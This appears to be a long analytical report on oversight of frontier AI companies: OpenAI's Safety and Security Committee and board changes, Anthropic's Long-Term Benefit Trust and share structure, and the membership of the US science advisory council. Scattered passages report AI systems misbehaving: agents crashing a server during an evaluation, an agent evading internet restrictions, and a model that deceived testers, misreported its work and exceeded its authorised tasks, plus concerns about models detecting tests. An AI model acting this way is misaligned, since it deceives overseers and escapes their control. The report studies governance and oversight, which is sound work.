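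The directors' complaints were mostly about honesty. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. But a director who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has more reason to mind a misleading answer about safety processes than one who thinks of AI as ordinary software. Most plausibly, distrust made the four want to act, and the board's small size and independence allowed them to. Their safety views may have made them less tolerant of being misled, but D'Angelo's vote suggests that a director could reach the same conclusion without such views.

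The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't keep him out. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. The employees had a planned share sale at risk, but they also complained, apparently sincerely, that the directors had never given them evidence for their accusations against Altman.

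Sutskever later testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced in board matters. Directors with more oversight expertise, such as people who had run a large company, would probably have prepared an explanation for employees and spoken to Microsoft before the vote. The decision might still have been reversed, but the employees would have lost one of their best arguments.

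### From three directors to a safety committee

Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chaired the new board, and its other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Fortune (2023) wrote that Summers might lack Altman's technical know-how but shared his optimism about AI. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The new directors brought the oversight expertise that the old board had lacked, but none was an AI researcher.

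The SSC was a response to more departures. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman systems, left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Later that month the board formed the SSC, with Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman as members, and gave it 90 days to make recommendations, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman, the chief executive, was therefore helping to judge his own company's safety practices. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined the board and the committee in June.

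Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He was its only AI researcher (The Bradford Era, *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety*, 2024). The board had gone almost nine months without one, and OpenAI launched a major model, GPT-4o, in that period. Kolter studies how to make models withstand attacks, and when he joined he was advising Gray Swan, an AI security start-up.

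Altman left the committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Taylor also left, and Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. According to The Decoder, senior managers would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee gained the power, with the full board, to delay a release. Together, the four members had expertise in machine learning, technology management, security and law.

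Since then most of the new directors have come from finance. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joined in January 2025. Simo left the board that year to run OpenAI's applications business, and Summers resigned in November after Congress published his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In July 2026, ahead of an expected stock-market listing, OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both run companies that buy from OpenAI, and Not For Private Gain warns that this may create conflicts of interest.

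| When | Directors | Machine-learning researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 1 |
| After Altman's return | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | 0 |
| March 2024 | Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo join | 0 |
| June to August 2024 | Nakasone and Kolter join | 1 |
| 2025 | Ogunlesi joins; Simo and Summers leave | 1 |
| July 2026 | Vélez and Vince join | 1 |
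| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins the nonprofit's board only | 2 |

Christiano appears to be the last director whom OpenAI added in 2026.

### What the attorneys general required

When OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The conditions they set are now the main public source on the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

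The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the SSC can halt a release and gives it oversight of the safety of "model development and deployment" throughout OpenAI. A contract between the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes this authority.

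If the company ignored the SSC, the Foundation could in theory enforce the contract or replace the company's board. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so replacing it would mean removing themselves. The memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on their duties to each board, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

Kolter, the SSC's chair, was the exception. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and must receive the same regular information as its directors. This is sensible because he can hear the commercial case for a launch without having a duty to the company's shareholders.

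Both states also wanted the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who sits only on its board, but their wording differs. Delaware asked for at least two such directors including Kolter, and Christiano clearly makes two. California asked that "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means already serving in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the longer-serving directors has to give up a seat at the company. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, reads the condition more loosely and would count a new director.

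The same group's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the company's first proposal, largely because of these safety provisions. Their reach is still uncertain because the contract behind the approval right and OpenAI's interpretation of "safety and security" are not public. The memorandum lets the SSC halt a release but does not specify whether it can stop a training run.

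### The committee at work

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and its requests for more data had held up other models. He also said nobody had pushed back. He was under oath, but OpenAI was defending its governance in that trial and had reason to want the committee to look effective. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respect the SSC, or because it asked only for short ones that made little difference to them.

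The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a veto over releases does little, whoever sits on the committee, if the dangerous decision is whether to keep testing an unreleased model. On 27 June OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later. The SSC's oversight also covers development, so Kolter could have demanded a say, but only if somebody had told him about the problem. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone did. OpenAI later said that the SSC would oversee its investigation.

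The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The Foundation doesn't need to do its own research, but the committee can overrule the company's safety judgments and should have people from outside the company to check them.

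### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. He led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models.

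Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The OpenAI Foundation announced a narrower role, as a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can therefore vote in the SSC on whether to stop a release, but not on the company's budget, which its directors set.

Christiano is keeping his government job, where he will recuse himself "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations", according to a footnote to the announcement. The recusal from evaluations is necessary because an OpenAI director should not be evaluating a competitor's model for the government, but it also means that CAISI loses one of the country's most experienced evaluators for the work he knows best. Even with the recusal, he may already know about other companies' models from earlier tests, and the announcement doesn't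 mention whether he still owns any OpenAI shares from his years there.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and warns that these estimates are subjective. He gives two reasons for concern. First, AI systems may soon be able to do all of the research that improves AI, in anywhere from several months to several years. Better systems would then supply more and better researchers, who would improve the systems further. If this feedback outweighs diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. He calls the evidence on this very uncertain. Second, developers train agents to maximize reward, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He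 thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical.

He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he lists slowing development among the things a company can do alone. He says he is neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

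The board knew all this when it chose him. The Foundation praised him for taking catastrophic risks seriously and for being an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. If the SSC becomes more cautious, this may be partly because directors who already wanted more caution picked a colleague who would argue for it.

Some people who share Christiano's worries think he made a mistake by joining the board. In the LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, one commenter argued that AI companies have captured much of the AI safety community, and took Christiano's decision as a commitment not to speak honestly about them. The commenter had resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre, partly over this. So far the charge looks premature, because Christiano said on the day he joined that OpenAI was not on track. The charge will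 be easier to judge after the SSC approves something that he would once have criticised.

### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI held back several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Christiano's arrival falls in the middle.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Relative to Christiano's arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Announced a pause in part of its training | 22 days before |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run | 12 days before |
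| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra | 6 days before |
| By 25 September | Paused training that lets its most capable models use external tools | About 16 days after |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 19 days after |

He can't have caused the August pause as a director, and he had no vote when Astra's release began. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's rules. TechCrunch reported that the SSC has the final decision on such releases, so the committee presumably let Astra go ahead. Kolter, its chair and only AI researcher, evidently did not stop the release of the most capable model OpenAI had ever sold. He may have been satisfied with the safeguards, or he may have failed to persuade the rest of the committee.

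The September pause is only weak evidence that Christiano influenced OpenAI. OpenAI attributed the pause to an agent that got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, 11 days after he joined. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes it as a temporary halt to training the top models on tasks that involve external tools. OpenAI had also paused after the previous incident, without him. If the chance of a pause was 80% without his influence and 90% with it, someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that he had influence should raise that only to 53%.

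The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest of the three cases to what the SSC has formal power to do. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. OpenAI confirmed the decision a day before its annual developer conference.

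*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) takes its headline from a comment by Jain, whose wording suggests the decision was fairly close. A committee's membership matters most in close decisions, but a manager explained this one in public, and the article doesn't mention the SSC.

The public accounts of both pauses mostly name only "OpenAI" as the decision-maker. Under the company's rules the executives decide first, so they are the most likely source of the two pauses and the shelving. If Jain's team and the executives had already agreed not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the SSC had nothing to veto. Christiano and Kolter could still have influenced the decision without acting, since managers may have dropped the model because they expected the committee to refuse it, though such expectations are rarely recorded.

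Other pressures were growing in September. Altman had publicly backed calls for slower development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Employees had helped defeat a board that acted against the chief executive in 2023, but by 2026 many were asking for more restraint, which would make a cautious decision easier for any board. To credit Christiano, one would need to know what the executives proposed before he spoke, what he asked for, and whether the proposal changed afterward.

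### Silence and dismissals

When Christiano joined the SSC, Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its approach to safety. Kolter may have good reasons to keep quiet, since directors owe the organisation confidentiality and details of a security failure can help attackers. But he could report how many releases the SSC has delayed, and for how long, without revealing anything dangerous. The public can't yet judge the committee by Christiano's own standard of verifiable behaviour.

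The SSC also depends on the company's safety staff to learn what is going wrong. In October 2026, three safety staff members whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote to the committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their sudden dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He had also studied why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, a problem the SSC would want to hear about early.

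OpenAI denied dismissing the three for voicing safety concerns and said it agreed with their aim of keeping advanced models open to monitoring, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. The letter was addressed to the company's overseers, but the company itself replied. An outsider can't tell from these two accounts whether the dismissals were fair. Even fair dismissals could discourage other employees who don't understand the reasons from approaching the committee.

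The four outside evaluators may give the committee another way to learn about problems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed its agreements with them on 16 November. Altman had promised something similar on 12 September, three days after Christiano's arrival. The timing is again misleading, because he was responding to a pledge by Anthropic. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

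Under an agreement with OpenAI, six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. Among other things, they will check whether models have tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from employees that it can't establish independently, it may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, but it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm it.

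## Anthropic's board and the trust that appoints most of it

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors but, with one exception, has no vote on releases. Its effect on a decision about a dangerous model therefore depends on whom the trustees pick, what those directors understand, and whether the founders and employees can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's SSC, by contrast, can stop a release but doesn't choose the company's directors.

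Ordinary investors now have a stake in these arrangements too. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of stock, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record.

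### From trustee to director

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, after a yearlong search. In its post about the Trust that September, Anthropic wrote that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. A trustee who wants another year therefore needs the other trustees' support, not management's.

The Trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value but lets the Trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. The share carries no vote on other shareholder business. The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and the company must notify them before certain big changes, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

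Suppose the trustees think the ambiguous model is too dangerous to sell, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, disagrees. The trustees can't dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can talk to the four directors they elected, but those directors owe their duties to the company and don't have to obey. If the other three directors back Amodei, all four would have to vote against the launch to stop it. If one of them refuses, the trustees can replace that director and wait for another vote. This might work in a dispute that lasts for months, but it is too slow when the launch is days away.

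Anthropic seems to have intended this. In 2023 it wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. As an example of the Trust's role, it described making sure that the company's leaders have reasons to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. The exception is that the Trust must approve any release that relies partly on marginal risk.

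On paper, the Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, but an empty seat can remove that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), found that only three of the Trust's four board seats were filled on 7 October. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have won a vote on a release with three of the six votes.

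### What the founders and employees can decide

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and only two of them, A and N, carry any right to the company's profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share on general matters, 49.9% of the total |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one share | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
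| T | The Trust, through one share | Who fills four of the seven board seats |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the general matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The founders can therefore fill those three seats and defeat any proposal from outside investors, but they can't use the Class F share to remove a director whom the Trust elected.

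The founders hold that share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* says any four of the seven can decide how it votes. If the founders can't agree, the share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes, as The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) explains. The seven could deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstained or left, but in a deadlock, ordinary shareholders would decide.

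The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus contained no founder share. The company added one in a later draft and kept it in the amended versions. The share has no fixed expiry date. After most of the co-founders have left and the share is gone, the board splits into three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL. Staggered terms slow hostile takeovers because a bidder can't replace the whole board in one election.

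The founders would gain much more power if they could change or abolish the Trust. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of shareholders do this without the trustees' consent. It said the required supermajorities would grow as the Trust gained power, but didn't give the percentages. The analyst "loops" found no such mechanism in the charter and concluded it must be in the Trust's own agreement, which was not public on 7 October.

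The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz studied the prospectus three weeks later and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This suggests that the "limited matters" on which Class E votes include the Trust's powers. If he is right, outside investors can't get rid of the Trust on their own, and the employees have the deciding vote in a dispute between the founders and the trustees.

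It isn't obvious which side Anthropic's employees would take. Most of OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive against the board in 2023, when a share sale was at risk. Anthropic's employees also have a lot of money in the company, and they could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. But many of them presumably joined because they worry about AI, and they might support trustees who made a good technical case for delay. Trustees who couldn't explain their case to a workforce full of AI researchers would probably lose.

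### Who the trustees and directors are

According to the prospectus, Anthropic intends the trustees to have "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four trustees serving on 21 October.

| Trustee | Background | Closest field on Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | Social enterprise |
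| Richard Fontaine | Runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | National security |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Public policy |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and government science adviser | National security |
| Vacant since August | | |

Nobody covers AI safety, the first field on the list, though Stubbs comes closest. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. He has also written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question, so he would quickly see why a score of 18 out of 40 proves little. He would be less likely to know how a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, or which tests the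 company should have run and didn't.

Bernanke has at least shown concern about AI risk. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted in a 2026 comment that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. His concern might make him more cautious when a decision is close, but it wouldn't help him judge whether it is.

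The six directors in place in October had a similar mix, apart from the founders.

| Director | Background | Who elects the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, co-founder and machine-learning researcher | Shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President, co-founder and chair of the board | Shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture investor at Spark Capital | Shareholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | The Trust |
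| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; former deputy White House chief of staff | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician and chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis | The Trust |
| Vacant on 7 October | | The Trust |

Anthropic didn't say who appointed Liddell when it announced his appointment, so the entry for his seat relies on a process of elimination by loops. Razavi used to hold a seat that preferred shareholders elected. The founders now hold a majority of the votes for that seat too.

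Dario Amodei is the only machine-learning researcher on the board, and he is also the manager the other directors most need to supervise. Hastings studied computer science and founded a software company before Netflix, which should help him follow a technical discussion.

### How the mix changed after 2023

The first trustees fitted Anthropic's description much better. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC, had clear contributory expertise in AI safety. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, which researches national security and AI policy. Shah came from social enterprise, as did Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action. Zach Robinson led Effective Ventures US, a charity in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes.

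Over about six months, Anthropic lost the three outsiders on its governing bodies who knew the most about AI risk. Matheny left in December 2023 to prevent conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that later became CAISI. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy left the board of directors the following month.

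None of these departures suggests that Anthropic wanted less expertise. People who understand frontier AI and don't work for a developer are in demand elsewhere, and their other jobs tend to conflict with overseeing Anthropic. The later appointments are harder to explain this way. Bahl and Robinson also left, and the Trust added Fontaine, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs as trustees. It appointed Jay Kreps, who co-founded the data-software company Confluent, to the board, followed by Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. None of these eight people is an AI researcher, so the trustees were probably looking for something else, though they may have approached researchers who turned them down.

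The Trust was also slow to use its power over the board. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of directors within four years. Under a schedule reported in 2024, it could have filled three of the five seats from that November. The company did not announce a majority of Trust-appointed directors until Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026. Kreps left 38 days later, and his seat was still empty in October. The Trust's majority had existed in practice for less than six weeks when Anthropic filed to go public.

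### The safety and risk committee

The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. The Reuters account of the prospectus doesn't mention the committee having a power like the SSC's to halt a release, so its influence may depend on how well it can persuade the other directors.

Anthropic announced in April that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That experience is useful for judging AI because drugmakers normally have to decide what a trial will measure before they see any results. A company that chooses afterward can nearly always find a flattering result. If Narasimhan saw the 45% score in the report and the 55% score in an appendix, he would probably ask which tools the testers had planned to use before they ran either test. He should also be comfortable with staged releases, since drugs go through small trials before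 large ones and companies keep looking for side effects after approval.

But Narasimhan has spent his career on the applicant's side of drug approval. A drugmaker argues for its medicine, and a regulator with its own scientists looks for flaws in the argument and can refuse approval. No American regulator does this for new AI models, so Narasimhan would have to look for the flaws himself, in a field where he doesn't know the common ones. A model, unlike a drug, may also be able to detect that it is being tested. Trial designers often hide from patients whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but it may be much harder to hide a test from a model trained on a great deal of text about tests.

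Liddell's expertise is almost entirely in oversight. Anthropic emphasised his 30 years of senior leadership in large organisations, including as finance chief of three companies. A finance chief spends much of his time with auditors and internal controls, and learns how bad news fails to reach the top. Liddell would be a good person to decide who must hear about warning signs like those at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, and how soon. His time in the White House should help him predict how officials will respond to an incident or a dangerous capability. He also directed a council there that worked on modernising the government's technology, but that work teaches little about whether a model can break into computer systems.

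Neither man is likely to notice which details are missing from a test report, so both would have to trust whoever explained it to them, most likely someone who reports to Amodei. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which would help if those evaluators can talk to the committee without a manager present.

The committee also has only two members, so a disagreement between them would leave it without a position. One of them already has a full-time job running Novartis. A third member who has run evaluations of frontier models would solve both problems.

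### The dispute over the Trust

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kingston similarly found foreign policy and economic disruption well represented on it, but loss of control over AI much less so. Kingston wrote this before Stubbs joined, but Stubbs is an astrophysicist, so the appointment doesn't change that balance much.

Anthropic's best reply is in its 2023 post, where it argued that ordinary corporate governance works badly when a business can greatly harm or benefit people who never signed a contract with it. In its view, public benefit status isn't enough, because the directors still answer only to shareholders. The Trust gives most directors someone else to answer to. If that is its main purpose, a trustee mostly needs independence and good judgment, and the founders can provide the technical knowledge. Anthropic describes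 the founders in its prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

OpenAI's experience in 2023 supports part of this argument, because the board's technical knowledge didn't make up for its failure to prepare employees or Microsoft for Sam Altman's firing. Hastings and Liddell would be much less likely to make that mistake. Well-known generalists may also be more convincing to politicians and the public if they have to explain why they overruled a popular chief executive.

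At Anthropic, the directors with technical knowledge are not the independent ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares, including some stock options, so his holding was worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. The generalists who defer to him on what a test means are relying on someone with that much money at stake in the answer. Amodei has publicly called for slower development and may be unusually willing to give up money for safety, but Anthropic set up the Trust so that nobody would have to rely on that willingness.

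Mowshowitz also expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely". This is probably right, but the Class F share is only part of the reason. Two founders are the chief executive and the chair of the board, and the managers under them prepare nearly everything that the independent directors read. Daniela Amodei also sits on the board's nominating committee, which gives a founder more influence. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust elects most of the board.

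The founders' control does protect the company from impatient investors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company expects the structure to make an unwanted merger or takeover harder. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that models are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

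For now he could afford to keep that promise. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and expected about $79 billion more from the listing. The combined amount is about three times the $69.8 billion it has to pay within 12 months under its purchase and lease commitments. But those commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was only $33 billion. Anthropic can probably pay for a delay of a few months, but a year or two would put it under heavy pressure from suppliers and lenders, whose influence doesn't depend on votes.

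The quickest way to answer the critics would be to fill the empty seats with people who know how to test frontier models. Anthropic found such a person in Christiano in 2023, though it might have to accept a candidate with some past connection to a developer. Generalists would still hold most of the seats on both bodies if the trustees filled their own vacancy and the one on the board this way.

### A trustee joins the company

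In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust, where he had helped choose members of Anthropic's board, to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. He is now part of the management that the board supervises.

There is no public evidence that Cuéllar was lenient with the company as a trustee, and Anthropic may have hired him because it had seen his work and liked it. But his move shows a gap in the idea of a "financially disinterested" trustee. A trustee who owns no shares can still hope for a well-paid job at the company, and that interest, unlike shares, can't be divested. The remaining trustees now know that such jobs are possible, so any effect would not be limited to Cuéllar.

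It would help to know when Cuéllar and the company began discussing the job, and whether he then stopped taking part in the Trust's decisions. Bernanke became a trustee in July, a month before Cuéllar left. Since trustees elect new trustees, Cuéllar may have voted on someone who would soon oversee Cuéllar's own employer.

Anthropic's 2023 post describes arrangements to insulate trustees from a financial interest in the company, but neither it nor Kahn's account of the move mentions a waiting period before trustees can work there. The Trust's unpublished agreement might contain such a rule, but if so, the period was short or someone waived it. Matheny and Christiano gave up their seats over possible conflicts with jobs at other organisations, and a job at Anthropic itself is a much more direct conflict.

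A trustee's move to the company doesn't give the founders control of the Trust. The other trustees stayed, and Stubbs joined them within about two months. Still, requiring trustees to wait a year before working for Anthropic would remove much of the temptation. It might deter some candidates, but probably fewer than the requirement to have no financial stake in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

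## Advisers to the United States government

Anthropic bars its trustees from having a financial stake in the company, but the White House applied no such rule when it chose the president's science advisers. On 25 March 2026, Donald Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Taylor (2026) noted in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all of them were current or former chief executives of big technology companies. In October, a new group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force asked PCAST to assess the risks of AI, which many of the council's members sell.

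### The first 13 members

Trump re-created PCAST by executive order in January 2025, with up to 24 seats for people from industry, academia and government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). He then left it without members for 14 months. Its co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI and crypto czar, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The table, which draws on a company-by-company account by R&D World, lists the other members with their training and their most obvious interest in AI.

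| Member | Position | Training | Interest in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | Computer science degree | His firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder, Google | Master's in computer science | Google's models and cloud business |
| Safra Catz | Executive vice chair, Oracle | Finance and law | Oracle's data centres |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive, Dell | No degree | AI servers |
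| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive, Oklo | Doctorate in nuclear engineering | Nuclear power for Meta's data centres |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder, Coinbase and Paradigm | Computer science degree | Paradigm's AI investments |
| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman, Oracle | Programmer without a degree | Oracle's data centres |
| David Friedberg | Chief executive, The Production Board | Astrophysics degree | Less direct: farming and biotech investments |
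| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | Master's in electrical engineering | AI chips |
| John Martinis | Physics professor, UC Santa Barbara | Doctorate in physics; Nobel Prize | Less direct: a quantum computing start-up |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Doctorate in plasma physics | Electricity for data centres |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD | Doctorate in electrical engineering | AI chips |
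| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Left Harvard before graduating | Meta's models |

The White House promised more appointments "in the near future", according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. In late October, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) still referred to Trump's appointment of the "first members". It is unclear whether he has added any since.

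Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* is right that Martinis is the only university researcher, but the headline's count of one scientist leaves out Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard, who also have doctorates in science or engineering. Martinis also works in industry, as chief technology officer of the start-up he co-founded.

Earlier councils were very different. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists, and only two of the seven from industry were chief executives. Trump chose both that council and the current one, so party doesn't explain the change. Joe Biden's council reached 30 members in September 2021, Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber reported at the time. According to a separate R&D World article, 20 of them belonged to the National Academies, which elect leading American scientists, engineers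 and doctors. At least three of the 13 people on Trump's current council are also members. The National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Brin, Huang and Su as members of its engineering academy.

That is two-thirds against about a quarter, but the comparison is a poor guide to who understands AI. The roster of Biden's PCAST lists a chemical engineer and a geophysicist among the co-chairs and a former defence secretary among the other members. The council did have at least one member with contributory expertise in AI, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz.

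### Chips, power stations and safety tests

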